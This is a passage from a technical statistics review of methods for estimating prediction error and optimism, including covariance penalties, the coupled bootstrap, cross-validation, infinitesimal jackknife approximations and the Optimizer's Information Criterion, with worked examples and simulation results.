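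The method also works for responses that aren't normal. In logistic regression, the analyst simulates each outcome using its fitted probability. For the field goal kicks, simulation gave an optimism of 0.012 with 100 kicks and 0.059 with 20, compared with 0.012 and 0.066 from Efron's formula. If the measure of error is the deviance ($-2$ times the log-likelihood), the covariance uses the fitted log-odds instead of the fitted value. AIC approximates the sum of these covariances by the number of parameters. In the transplant simulations of *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error*, with 200 patients and 17 parameters, the simulated sum averaged 23.1, so AIC's penalty would have been about a quarter smaller than the simulated one.

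For nonlinear fits, the simulated covariances depend on the means used to generate the data. Efron suggests taking these means from a larger model than the one under assessment, which reduces bias but adds variance. The largest possible model uses the observed responses as the means.

### Perturbing the observed responses

Leo Breiman in 1992 and Jianming Ye in 1998 both assumed a model for the noise. Ye's generalized degrees of freedom are the sum, over all observations, of each fitted value's sensitivity to its own response. To estimate these sensitivities, the analyst adds normal noise with variance $\alpha\sigma^2$ to the observed responses, refits the model, and repeats this $B$ times. For each observation, the covariance between the perturbed response and its new fitted value, divided by $\alpha\sigma^2$, estimates the sensitivity.

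With $\alpha=1$, the method is a parametric bootstrap centred on the data. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the slopes of a smooth fit become derivatives and the method becomes a numerical version of SURE. Researchers in signal processing independently published this version in 2008. Breiman and Ye advised against small perturbations and preferred $\alpha$ above one half.

Zhang comments on an article by Efron, and another discussant of that article compared perturbation with a parametric bootstrap centred on a moderately large model. In five simulated settings where AIC had chosen the model, the bias in the estimated total error ranged from −4.5 to −1.6 for perturbation and from −21.0 to −0.3 for the parametric bootstrap.

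It is unclear what Ye's method estimates when $\alpha$ is neither very small nor tuned to the problem. Oliveira and colleagues tested the Breiman–Ye approach on regressions with 100 observations and 200 predictors. The approach was unbiased for ridge regression at every $\alpha$. At large $\alpha$, it overestimated the error of a lasso with a fixed penalty weight and underestimated the error of a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

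Their own method, the coupled bootstrap, has a known target. From one vector of normal noise $\omega$ with variance $\sigma^2$, it makes two copies of the data:

$$y^*=y+\sqrt\alpha\,\omega,\qquad y^\dagger=y-\omega/\sqrt\alpha.$$

The covariance between corresponding entries of $y^*$ and $y^\dagger$ is $\sigma^2-\sigma^2=0$, and for normal data zero covariance means independence. The analyst can therefore fit the model to $y^*$ and test it on $y^\dagger$ as if $y^\dagger$ were new data. Because $y^\dagger$ is noisier than new data would be, the analyst subtracts $\|\omega\|^2/\alpha$ from the total squared error and averages the result over $B$ draws of $\omega$. This average is an unbiased estimate of the error on new responses for a model fitted to data with noise variance $(1+\alpha)\sigma^2$. It is unbiased for any fitting procedure, including one that selects variables or whose fit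 changes discontinuously with the data.

The choice of $\alpha$ trades bias against simulation noise. A small $\alpha$ keeps the fitting data close to the original but makes the test copy extremely noisy. In the regression with 10 parameters, 100 observations and noise variance 1, where the true error at the same inputs is 1.10, the trade-off is:

| $\alpha$ | Bias | Standard deviation of simulation noise, 100 draws | Draws that reduce it to 0.01 |
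|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.02 | 540 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.06 | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 36,000 |

For small $\alpha$, the bias is proportional to $\alpha$ and the simulation variance to $1/(B\alpha)$, so Oliveira and colleagues recommend increasing $B$ in proportion to $1/\alpha$. Their general bound shows that $\alpha=0.14/\sqrt n$ keeps the bias below a tenth of the error in excess of the noise. For 100 observations this gives 0.014, which is conservative, since 0.1 is enough in this regression.

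The perturbation can be larger when choosing between models than when estimating their error. In an image-denoising example, even $\alpha=0.5$ led to nearly the same penalty weight as SURE. Using the same noise draws for all candidates helps, as it does with bootstrap samples.

### A fit that jumps

Best-subset selection fits least squares to the predictors that reduce the error enough to justify including them. With orthonormal predictors, it keeps each coefficient above a threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero, which is called hard thresholding. Suppose there are 100 responses with mean 0 and variance 1, each with its own coefficient, and the threshold is 1. A response of 1.2 is then fitted as 1.2, and a response of 0.8 is fitted as 0.

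The slope is 1 for a response that survives and 0 for one that doesn't. On average 31.7 responses survive, so Stein's formula gives 31.7 degrees of freedom. The covariance for each response is actually

$$E\big[y^2;\,|y|\ge1\big]=P(|y|\ge1)+2\phi(1)=0.317+0.484=0.801,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The true total is 80.1. The missing 48.4 come from the jumps at 1 and −1, where the fitted value changes by 1 but the derivative on either side doesn't register it. Tibshirani calls this part the search degrees of freedom, since it is the cost of searching for a model.

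The error estimates for this example, averaged over data sets and with unlimited simulation, are:

| Quantity | Expected squared error per response |
|---|---|
| Apparent error | 0.20 |
| Stein's formula | 0.83 |
| Parametric bootstrap, centred on the thresholded fit | 1.96 |
| Coupled bootstrap, $\alpha=0.1$ | 1.91 |
| True error on new responses | 1.80 |

Stein's formula gives an estimate below 1, the error that someone who knew every mean exactly would have. The parametric bootstrap estimate is somewhat high because the method treats the surviving noise as signal. Ye's method has the same problem as Stein's formula if the perturbations are tiny. Almost no data set has a response exactly at the threshold, so a small enough perturbation never moves a response across it, and the estimate is again the 31.7 given by Stein's formula.

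*Stein COnsistent Risk Estimator (SCORE) for hard thresholding* (Deledalle and Peyré, 2013) derives a corrected estimate of the degrees of freedom. The estimate is still biased, but its error vanishes in large samples under a mild condition.

The shortfall also occurs when the predictors aren't orthonormal. *Degrees of Freedom for Piecewise Lipschitz Estimators* (2016) proves that best-subset selection always has more degrees of freedom than the derivative gives. In a simulation by Tibshirani with 10 correlated predictors, fits that selected slightly under three variables on average used about nine degrees of freedom. Ye derived the degrees of freedom used in choosing a fixed number $k$ of orthogonal predictors when none has any effect. They equal the expected sum of the $k$ largest squares among independent standard normal variables, so choosing the best one of 100 predictors uses about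 7.7.

### Why cross-validation is noisier

In 2004 Efron argued that cross-validation is a randomised version of a covariance penalty. Least squares shows why. Let $\tilde\mu_i$ be the prediction of $y_i$ from a fit to the other observations. Putting $y_i$ back moves its fitted value a fraction $M_{ii}$ of the way from $\tilde\mu_i$ towards $y_i$, which leaves a residual of $(1-M_{ii})(y_i-\tilde\mu_i)$. The correction that leave-one-out cross-validation makes at this point is therefore

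$$(y_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2-(y_i-\hat y_i)^2=(2M_{ii}-M_{ii}^2)(y_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2.$$

If we hold the other observations fixed and redraw $y_i$ many times from the noise model, centred at $\tilde\mu_i$, its squared deviation from $\tilde\mu_i$ averages $\sigma^2$. For small $M_{ii}$, the correction therefore averages about $2M_{ii}\sigma^2$, which is the covariance penalty for that point. Cross-validation uses only the observed deviation, and for normal noise the standard deviation of a squared deviation is about 1.4 times its mean.

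Rao–Blackwellisation averages out randomness that carries no information about the target, and it cannot increase the variance. Efron's result extends it to other error measures, but only approximately. The bootstrap on resampled cases has the same extra noise. For least squares, its correction and TIC's are both roughly $(2/n)\sum_iM_{ii}r_i^2$, where $r_i$ is the residual. Cp replaces every $r_i^2$ with $\sigma^2$.

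The gain from assuming a noise model depends on the problem, and Zhang asked for it to be calculated in specific cases. In the 10-parameter regression, suppose every $M_{ii}$ is 0.1. The corrections based on squared residuals then have a standard deviation of about 0.03, whereas Cp with known variance always adds 0.2. The residual-based corrections are also largest when the apparent error is largest, so the corrected error has a standard deviation of 0.16, compared with 0.13 for Cp. The gain is modest because the residual-based correction averages over 100 squared residuals.

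For binary outcomes the gain can be much larger. In Efron's experiment with logistic regression on 20 cases, the true optimism of the misclassification rate was 0.088. The formula and cross-validation both estimated it with little bias, but the standard deviation of cross-validation's estimates was more than four times that of the formula's. Cross-validation's correction could only be a multiple of 0.05, because each prediction that changes from right to wrong, or back, shifts it by 1/20.

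The transplant simulations in *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* compare estimates of the whole error. Over 100 simulated sets of outcomes, the root-mean-square distance from the true total deviance was 54.2 for the apparent error, 48.8 for cross-validation and 34.8 for the covariance penalty. Cross-validation was only slightly better than no correction. But the design of the simulations favoured the penalty, because its logistic noise model had the same form as the one that generated the outcomes, and the true error was defined for the same 200 patients' inputs.

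### When the noise model is wrong

In a rejoinder that follows Zhang's comment, Efron says that covariance penalties have better estimation properties "at the expense of increased assumptions". For Cp, the main assumption is that the variance is constant. Suppose that in the 10-parameter regression, ten of the 100 observations have $M_{ii}=0.55$ and noise variance 4, while the other ninety have $M_{ii}=0.05$ and noise variance 2/3. The average variance is still 1, so Cp would add 0.20. The true optimism is

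$$\frac{2}{100}\,(10\times4\times0.55+90\times\tfrac23\times0.05)=0.50.$$

Cp misses more than half of the optimism here because the noisiest observations also have the most influence on their own fitted values. Cross-validation would detect this, since its correction at each point uses that point's deviation.

A penalty derived for uncorrelated data may also need changing when errors are correlated, as in Zhang's examples of brain imaging and financial time series. Stein's formula and the coupled bootstrap require normal noise unless the fit is linear. The parametric bootstrap allows other distributions, but *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* warns that simulating from the wrong model can make its penalty too small.

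### New inputs

A covariance penalty targets the error on new responses at the same inputs, even when the noise model is right. Efron ran 20 trials with 20 observations each, fitting a straight line and scoring the estimates against both kinds of true error:

| Mean squared error of the estimate | Same inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent error | 0.31 | 2.09 |
| Cp | 0.35 | 1.71 |
| Bootstrap on resampled cases | 0.92 | 1.33 |
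| Cross-validation | 1.60 | 1.47 |

Cp was far more accurate than cross-validation for the same inputs, but slightly less accurate for new ones. (The apparent error does well in the first column partly because mean squared error favours estimates that are too low.) Twenty trials are too few to settle the order in the second column.

For least squares, Rosset and Tibshirani's formula adds the part of the penalty that Cp misses when the inputs are new. Under the assumptions given earlier, it replaces the factor 2 in Cp with $2+(p+1)/(n-p-1)$. Efron still leaned towards Cp for comparing models, even when predicting at new inputs, because having a less variable estimate matters more for comparison than estimating exactly the right quantity. He considered the evidence for this "by no means overwhelming".

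## How much computation does each correction take?

The analytical formula takes one fit, a gradient of the loss for each of the $n$ observations, and a linear solve with the Hessian. The bootstrap takes $B$ refits, leave-one-out cross-validation takes $n$, and a nested bootstrap takes the number of outer resamples times the number of inner resamples. The formula usually takes far less computation than the other methods, but someone has to derive it first, and for some estimators its derivatives take longer to compute than several refits.

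Newton's method, a standard way to fit a logistic regression, computes a new Hessian at every step. With $p = 100$ parameters and $n = 10{,}000$ observations, each Hessian takes about $np^2$ = 100 million multiplications, and solving with it adds only about $p^3/3$, or 0.3 million. A fit that converges in seven steps therefore takes about 700 million. The formula also uses the Hessian at the final parameters and the gradient covariance, which each take about another 100 million.

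| Correction | Refits | Total work, counted in fits |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0 | 1.3 |
| Tenfold cross-validation | 10 | 10 |
| Bootstrap, 200 draws | 200 | 201 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 10,000 | 10,001 |
| Nested bootstrap, 200 draws at each level | 40,200 | 40,201 |

Running refits in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The table overstates the computation needed for leave-one-out, because a refit that starts from the original parameters may need only one or two optimization steps. For least squares, leave-one-out needs no refits at all, because the residuals of the omitted observations can be calculated from the ordinary residuals.

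The formula loses its advantage as the number of parameters $p$ grows. Computing a full Hessian takes at least about as much work as computing $p$ gradients of the average loss. If a model has 10,000 parameters and its fit takes 1,000 gradient steps, the Hessian takes as much computation as ten fits.

### The cost of deriving the formula

To bootstrap a new estimator, the analyst only reruns the fitting code, whereas the formula requires the estimator's influence function. For a fit that minimises a smooth average loss, this function is $-H^{-1}g(x)$, and automatic differentiation can now compute the gradients $g(x)$ and the Hessian $H$ from the code for the loss. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, argue that this removes the tedium that used to put statisticians off such methods.

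Even with automatic differentiation, the analyst still has to work out which formula applies, because constraints and fitting in several stages both change the influence function. If the loss has corners, as in the Laplace model, automatic differentiation can fail altogether.

### Where the formula and the bootstrap meet

A bootstrap sample amounts to a set of counts $w_1,\dots,w_n$, where $w_i$ is the number of times that observation $i$ appears. In the original data every count is 1. Let $\hat\theta_w$ be the parameters refitted with these counts. The refit's average log-likelihood on its own bootstrap sample exceeds its average on the original data by

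$$\frac1n\sum_i(w_i-1)\,\ell(x_i,\hat\theta_w).$$

Each count has mean 1, so the average of this expression over all draws is $\frac1n\sum_i\mathrm{Cov}\big(w_i,\ell(x_i,\hat\theta_w)\big)$. These covariances again measure self-influence, since the refit predicts an observation better when that observation appears more often.

The infinitesimal jackknife replaces each refit with a linear step along the influence functions:

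$$\hat\theta_w\approx\hat\theta+\frac1n\sum_j(w_j-1)\,\hat\varphi_j.$$

If we also treat each log-likelihood as linear over this step, the optimism for one draw becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_i(w_i-1)\,\ell(x_i,\hat\theta)+\frac1{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j(w_i-1)(w_j-1)\,\hat s_i^\top\hat\varphi_j.$$

The single sum averages zero. For the double sum we need the variances and covariances of the counts, which follow a multinomial distribution. Each count has variance $1-1/n$, and any two counts have covariance $-1/n$, because the total is fixed and one observation can appear more often only if others appear less often. The average over draws is therefore

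$$\frac1{n^2}\Big[\sum_i\hat s_i^\top\hat\varphi_i-\frac1n\Big(\sum_i\hat s_i\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\sum_j\hat\varphi_j\Big)\Big]=\frac1{n^2}\sum_i\hat s_i^\top\hat\varphi_i .$$

The product of sums is zero because the influence functions sum to zero over the sample. The remaining term is the GIC correction, expressed per observation. Simulating the linear steps would only add noise to it.

We can check this with the observations 1, 2, 3 and 10. Their deviations from the mean are −3, −2, −1 and 6. For squared error, the gradient is −2 times the deviation and the influence function is the deviation itself, so the negated products are 18, 8, 2 and 72. They sum to 100, and dividing by $4^2$ gives 6.25, which is also the average over all 256 bootstrap samples. The two values agree exactly because the mean is a linear functional and the squared error has the same curvature for every observation.

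For other estimators, the linear step only approximates the refit. If we estimate the variance of the same four numbers, the draw 2, 2, 10, 1 gives 13.19 when refitted and 13.25 by the linear step. But the draw 10, 10, 10, 10 gives 0 when refitted and 36 by the linear step. Giordano and colleagues use the same kind of case, with all the weight on one observation, to show where the approximation fails.

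A quadratic step gives the correct value of 0 for that draw, because the variance is a quadratic functional. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, show how to compute such steps to any order. All the orders reuse a single factorisation of the Hessian, so after the first step each new set of counts requires only matrix-vector products and further derivatives. They also show that bootstrapping with linear steps gives the same standard errors as the usual normal approximation. The bootstrap's advantages over that approximation come from the higher-order terms.

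Conversely, an analyst can recover the influence functions from refits. The linear step implies that $\hat\varphi_i\approx n\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,\hat\theta_w)$, so the covariance between an observation's count and the refitted parameters estimates its influence without any derivation. *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) presents a related method, which regresses the refits on the counts. Both methods need many more refits than observations, because when the two numbers are equal, the simulation noise in each estimated covariance is about as large as a typical influence.

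### Approximate leave-one-out

Leaving out observation $i$ means setting its count to 0 and keeping the others at 1. The infinitesimal jackknife then approximates the refitted parameters by $\hat\theta-\hat\varphi_i/n$. Scoring observation $i$ at these parameters gives an approximate leave-one-out estimate without refitting. Expanding the score to first order gives the analytic correction again, so the analytic, bootstrap and leave-one-out corrections have the same leading term.

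A Newton step is more accurate. It uses the Hessian of the remaining observations instead of the full one:

$$\hat\theta_{-i}\approx\hat\theta+(nH-h_i)^{-1}g_i,$$

where $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on observation $i$. The infinitesimal jackknife uses $(nH)^{-1}g_i$. For least squares the Newton step is exact because the loss is quadratic. It divides each residual by $1-M_{ii}$, whereas the infinitesimal jackknife multiplies it by $1+M_{ii}$. If every $M_{ii}$ equals $p/n$, the expected estimates for the earlier regressions are:

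| Expected squared error (100 observations, noise variance 1) | 10 parameters | 50 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Infinitesimal jackknife | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Newton step, same as exact leave-one-out | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| True error at new inputs | 1.11 | 2.02 |

The choice of approximation hardly matters with 10 parameters, but with 50 only the Newton step comes close to the true error. The Newton step generally requires inverting a new Hessian for every observation, which is why Giordano and colleagues prefer the infinitesimal jackknife. In logistic and similar regressions, though, removing one observation changes the Hessian by a rank-one matrix, so updating the inverse takes about $p^2$ operations instead of $p^3$.

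If the gradients stay bounded, the infinitesimal jackknife's error in the leave-one-out parameters is at most of order $1/n^2$. Leaving out one observation changes the data much less than drawing a bootstrap sample, which omits about 37 per cent of the observations, so a linear step approximates leave-one-out refits better than bootstrap refits.

Giordano and colleagues tested the method on simulated logistic and Poisson regressions with 100 coefficients, using 50 data sets and a test set of 100,000 points. The approximation was always somewhat lower than exact leave-one-out, but the difference was small compared with the optimism that both methods removed. The reason may be the same as in least squares, where $1+M_{ii}$ is always less than $1/(1-M_{ii})$. For logistic regression, the approximation took roughly a tenth as long as exact leave-one-out.

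They also applied the approximation to the activity of 1,000 mouse genes at 14 time points after an influenza infection. The analysis fits a smooth curve to each gene, clusters the curves, and uses cross-validation over the time points to choose how flexible the curves should be. The model has about 39,000 parameters. One fit took about 42 seconds, and computing the Hessian took about 360 seconds, as long as between eight and nine fits. Cross-validation with few refits was therefore about as fast as the approximation, while the largest cross-validation runs took up to ten times as long. Two hundred bootstrap refits at 42 seconds each would take more than two hours.

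Giordano and colleagues could invert a Hessian with 39,000 rows, and so about 1.5 billion entries, only because nearly all the entries were zero. The approximation also worked poorly when the optimiser stopped where the gradient was still fairly large, as first-order and quasi-Newton methods often did. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't depend on reaching an optimum, since it scores whatever parameters the optimiser returns.

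### The Optimizer's Information Criterion

The most detailed timings of an analytic correction come from operations research, where people fit models in order to make decisions. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, consider a decision, such as a portfolio, that depends on fitted parameters $\hat\theta$. Let $c_i(\theta)$ be the cost of that decision when observation $i$ occurs. Their criterion (OIC) estimates the expected cost on new data as

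$$\mathrm{OIC}=\frac1n\sum_ic_i(\hat\theta)-\frac1{n^2}\sum_i\nabla c_i(\hat\theta)^\top\hat\varphi_i .$$

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is GIC on a different scale. The loss can be any sufficiently smooth function, and it need not be the criterion used to choose $\hat\theta$. When $\hat\theta$ minimises the average loss without constraints, the correction is $\mathrm{tr}(\hat H^{-1}\hat J)/n$, as in TIC.

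Constraints remove some of the directions in which the fit can follow the noise. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that keep the binding constraints satisfied, and let $H_\alpha$ be the Hessian of the cost plus the curvature of those constraints, weighted by their Lagrange multipliers. For a fit that minimises the average cost, the correction becomes

$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big\{(PH_\alpha P)^{+}J\big\},$$

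where $^+$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it is not zero. Suppose we estimate ten means whose total is known, with noise variance 1 and 50 observations of each. Without the constraint, the optimism of the summed squared error is $2\times10/50=0.40$. With it, the data can move the fit in only nine directions, and the optimism falls to 0.36.

The main conditions are that the expected objective is smooth with an invertible Hessian, and that the optimiser's solution has an objective value within much less than $1/n$ of the true minimum. The set of binding constraints must also stay the same when the data change slightly. Linear programs violate these conditions because their objective has no curvature and their solutions jump between corners. Iyengar and colleagues handle them by adding a small smoothing term. As with TIC, the model for the data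 need not be correct.

The cost function can have corners as long as its expectation is smooth. In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock at 2 per unit before knowing demand, then sells what customers want at 5 per unit. The profit has a corner where demand equals the order. If the seller chooses the order that would have been most profitable on past data, the optimism is $c(r-c)/(n\,r f)$, where $c$ is the unit cost, $r$ is the price, $n$ is the number of observations and $f$ is the density of demand at the best order. For exponential demand with mean 100, $f$ is 0.004 and the optimism with 50 observations is 6, about 5 per cent of the best achievable profit of 117. In practice, the seller has to estimate $f$. A seller who instead chooses the order by fitting a normal distribution to demand needs a different gradient and influence function from one who fits an exponential distribution.

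Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, note that the gradient, Hessian and influence function that an analytical correction can require are hard to obtain for decision rules in some constrained problems. They use a bootstrap instead to correct estimates of a risk measure that gives great weight to extreme losses, for use in pricing insurance. The ordinary bootstrap still understates the risk because the observed sample contains too few extreme losses, so they draw the bootstrap samples from a distribution fitted to the data with special attention to its tail.

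### Timings for portfolios

Iyengar and colleagues tested OIC on portfolios of 10 assets with 50 observations of the returns, averaging over 200 simulated instances. The objective to be minimised combines the portfolio's variance, its negative return, and a penalty on large weights. Three of the rules for choosing a portfolio minimise the average objective on the data, using one common weight, one weight for each of two asset classes, or a free weight for each asset. Estimate-then-optimise fits normal distributions to the returns and finds the best portfolio under them. Robust optimisation minimises the largest average objective over all distributions close to the observed one.

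The table gives the error remaining after each correction, with the seconds per instance in brackets. A positive error means the estimated cost was too high.

| Rule | True optimism | OIC | Fivefold cross-validation | Tenfold cross-validation | Approximate leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common weight | 0.036 | +0.014 (0.0010) | +0.024 (0.0019) | +0.019 (0.0037) | +0.017 (0.0041) |
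| Two class weights | 0.070 | +0.008 (0.0044) | +0.022 (0.17) | −0.003 (0.34) | +0.004 (0.0081) |
| Free weights | 0.091 | +0.005 (0.0016) | +0.025 (0.0021) | +0.018 (0.0038) | −0.011 (0.0041) |
| Estimate-then-optimise | 0.030 | +0.005 (0.55) | −0.008 (0.27) | +0.006 (0.42) | +0.005 (3.2) |
| Robust optimisation | 0.089 | −0.006 (0.0016) | +0.025 (2.9) | −0.004 (6.6) | −0.023 (0.0043) |

For robust optimisation, OIC is about eleven times as fast as tenfold cross-validation when both times include the original fit, as the number of refits would suggest. The times in the table give a ratio of about 4,000. The paper describes each time as including the original fit, but the 0.0016 seconds for OIC can't include it, because ten refits took 6.6 seconds, so one fit must take roughly 0.6 seconds.

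For estimate-then-optimise, OIC was slower than both versions of cross-validation. Fitting the normal distributions requires only a mean and a variance for each asset, so finding the portfolio takes most of the time. OIC finds only one portfolio but also has to compute how that portfolio changes with each of the 20 parameters. Approximate leave-one-out was the slowest because it still has to find a new portfolio for each of the 50 omitted observations, and the refitting it avoids takes little time.

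Cross-validation with few folds tends to overestimate out-of-sample loss because it fits on less data. Iyengar and colleagues show that $K$-fold cross-validation overestimates it by approximately the estimation loss divided by $K-1$. For free weights and 100 observations, the true optimism was 0.045 and OIC's average estimate was 0.047. Twofold, fivefold and tenfold cross-validation gave estimates of 0.078, 0.055 and 0.051. The estimation loss is half the optimism in this case, so the approximation gives 0.068, 0.051 and 0.048, slightly below the measured values.

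OIC chose between settings as well as tenfold cross-validation did, with about a tenth of the computation. In a problem with 5 assets, 100 observations and a limit on the portfolio weights, OIC found the best limit in 65 per cent of 200 trials, tenfold cross-validation in 63 per cent, and the apparent cost in 6 per cent.

The newsvendor experiments also include a bootstrap with 10 draws, for which the paper gives no timings. It doubles the apparent cost and subtracts the average apparent cost of the refits. Unlike the optimism bootstrap, it never scores a refit on the original data. It therefore measures how much fitting lowers the apparent error but not how much it raises the error on the population, and removes only about half of the optimism. According to the paper's appendix, it removes the whole leading term, but a sample mean under squared error is a counterexample. For the observations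 1, 2, 3 and 10, the apparent error is 12.5 and the apparent errors of the refits average 9.375, so this method gives $2 \times 12.5 - 9.375 \approx 15.6$, whereas the optimism bootstrap gives 18.75.

### Cheap corrections with many parameters

The last experiment in the paper predicts the quality ratings of wines from their chemical properties. The data contain 6,498 wines, and the models are fitted to 650 or 1,950 of them by squared error. The performance measure ignores squared errors below a threshold, so the fitting and evaluation criteria differ. The remaining wines provide a nearly unbiased estimate of the true loss. The results, averaged over 100 random splits, include these four models:

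| Average loss, multiplied by 100 | Linear with ridge penalty, 650 wines | Quadratic, 650 wines | Quadratic, 1,950 wines | Neural network, 1,950 wines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 | 92 | 92 | 185 |
| Apparent | 34.2 | 24.2 | 28.2 | 27.2 |
| OIC | 36.2 | 41.0 | 35.5 | 34.7 |
| OIC with adjusted influence functions | 37.0 | 50.7 | 37.5 | 34.9 |
| Approximate leave-one-out | 37.2 | 75.7 | 36.1 | 34.6 |
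| Fivefold cross-validation | 37.2 | 83.8 | 40.7 | 39.7 |
| Remaining wines | 36.7 | 62.0 | 38.1 | 37.1 |
| Seconds, OIC | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 180 |
| Seconds, fivefold cross-validation | 0.002 | 0.084 | 0.015 | 830 |

For the quadratic model with 650 wines, OIC removed only 44 per cent of the optimism, so its estimate was still too optimistic. Fivefold cross-validation was too pessimistic by almost exactly the same amount, and the same happened with 1,950 wines. OIC was therefore about as accurate as fivefold cross-validation at both sample sizes.

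With 92 parameters and 650 wines, the average $M_{ii}$ is 0.14. The least-squares calculation above suggests that the formula would recover about 80 per cent of the optimism if every wine had this value. A few unusual wines, whose squared features give them far more influence, probably account for much of the difference. The adjusted version divides each wine's influence by $1-M_{ii}$, as an exact leave-one-out calculation does for linear regression, and removes 70 per cent of the optimism.

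OIC and cross-validation took similar time when the fit was a simple regression, though OIC was sometimes slower. For the neural network, OIC took three minutes and cross-validation took fourteen. The adjusted version of OIC took about four seconds because it replaces the network's Hessian with the gradient covariance.

### Bootstraps with few refits

Some newer bootstrap methods need very few refits, but they produce confidence intervals and don't correct bias. Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, shows that a single refit can be enough for a valid interval in large samples. The difference between a refit and the original estimate has approximately the same normal distribution as the difference between the original estimate and the truth, and the two differences are approximately independent. Their ratio therefore follows Student's t distribution, with one degree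 of freedom for each refit.

Using fewer refits widens the interval. For a normally distributed estimate, a 95 per cent interval from one refit is on average about five times as wide as one from unlimited refits. The average interval is 25 per cent wider with five refits and 11 per cent wider with ten. *Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation* (2022) extends the theory to problems where the number of dimensions grows almost as fast as the sample size. In its experiments, intervals from one refit contained the true value close to 95 per cent of the time, while two standard types of bootstrap interval with ten refits contained it only about 80 per cent of the time.

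Such an interval would in principle also help with corrected performance, where nested resampling can take 4,000,000 refits. With the formula as the inner correction, each outer sample needs only one refit and one Hessian, and ten outer samples may then be enough.

The same method doesn't work for the optimism itself. We can widen an interval to allow for a noisy estimate of spread, but a bias correction needs an accurate average. For 100 normal observations and two parameters, one draw of the reduced-noise bootstrap has a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the optimism it estimates is only about 2.

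An analyst who has already derived the influence function can also reduce the number of refits by calculating the optimism in each bootstrap sample from both the actual refit and the linear step. The formula gives the exact average of the linear version over all draws, so the refits only have to estimate the average difference between the two versions, which the analyst adds to the formula's value. Statisticians call the linear version a control variate.

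The difference varies much less than the optimism itself. For normal data and a normal model with unknown mean and variance, a third-order expansion of the difference gives a variance of about $61.5/n$ per draw, compared with about 4 for the reduced-noise bootstrap. With 400 observations, reducing the standard error of the total correction to 0.1 takes about 15 refits instead of 415. With 1,600 observations, four refits are enough.

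## How does the bootstrap fare with data-driven model selection and flexible learners?

The bootstrap can account for data-driven model selection if the analyst repeats every step of the model building in each bootstrap sample. But it leaves much of the optimism uncorrected when a learner is flexible enough to memorise its data, because each bootstrap sample contains most of the original observations.

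Before fitting a final model, medical researchers often fill in missing values, choose predictors and tune a penalty. Each step uses the data and can add optimism. AIC counts only the parameters in the final model, so if that model uses the best of 100 pure-noise predictors, AIC corrects for one degree of freedom instead of 7.7. A bootstrap that keeps the chosen predictor and refits only its coefficient also misses the optimism from the search. To include it, the analyst has to repeat the search through all 100 predictors in each bootstrap sample.

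The same applies to missing values. Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, recommend drawing the bootstrap samples from the incomplete data and filling the gaps separately in each one. Filling the gaps first can carry information from the fitting data into the test data. The study of 3,532 breast cancer patients that motivated their article had filled the gaps before drawing the samples.

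### How much optimism does a search add?

Reiss, Huang and colleagues (2012), in *Resampling-based information criteria for best-subset regression*, measured the effect in linear regression. For a correct model chosen in advance, with $p$ coefficients including the intercept and normal errors, the exact optimism on the scale of $-2$ times the log-likelihood is

$$\frac{n(2p+2)}{n-p-2}.$$

The corrected AIC (AICc) uses this penalty, which is too small for the best of all subsets of a given size because the search favours subsets that happen to fit the noise. Reiss and colleagues therefore modified EIC. In each bootstrap sample, they search again for the best subset of that size, fit it, and score it on the original data. They also built a cross-validation version, which repeats the search each time it leaves out some of the data.

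They simulated 50 observations with 20 candidate predictors, some of which had real effects. The table gives the average penalty for a model of the true size:

| Predictors with real effects | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICc, no allowance for the search | 4.3 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 32.4 |
| Cross-validation, search repeated | 4.3 | 12.2 | 42.9 | 62.6 |
| Bootstrap, search repeated | 4.2 | 10.8 | 72.2 | 147.4 |

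With no predictors, there is nothing to search for and the methods agree. With six or ten predictors, the cross-validation estimates suggest that the search roughly doubles the optimism. The true values are unknown, but the bootstrap estimate of 147 is probably much too high. Even without a search, the bootstrap overestimates optimism in samples this small. For fixed models with 50 observations, its penalty was typically 5 too high with 10 coefficients. With 20 coefficients, the correct penalty is 75 and the bootstrap penalty was typically 111 too high.

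Repeating the search protected well against false findings. When none or two of the predictors had real effects, the bootstrap criterion selected predictors almost perfectly. When ten had real effects, it missed many of them, and its predictions were the worst of the seven methods compared. Reiss and colleagues also tried a faster bootstrap that kept the subset chosen from the original data and only refitted its coefficients. It selected many irrelevant predictors, as did the criteria that didn't account for the search.

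The choice of penalty changed the conclusions on real data too. Reiss and colleagues considered ten connections between brain regions as possible predictors of a depression score in 43 people. Of the 1,023 possible models with at least one connection, 78 scored better than the model with none by AIC, 56 by AICc, and only one by the bootstrap criterion.

### Tuning is also a search

An analyst who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best cross-validated score will usually report a score that is too good. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, explain this with Jensen's inequality. If the estimated losses $m_1,\dots,m_C$ of $C$ settings are each unbiased, then

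$$E[\min(m_1,\dots,m_C)]\le\min(E[m_1],\dots,E[m_C]).$$

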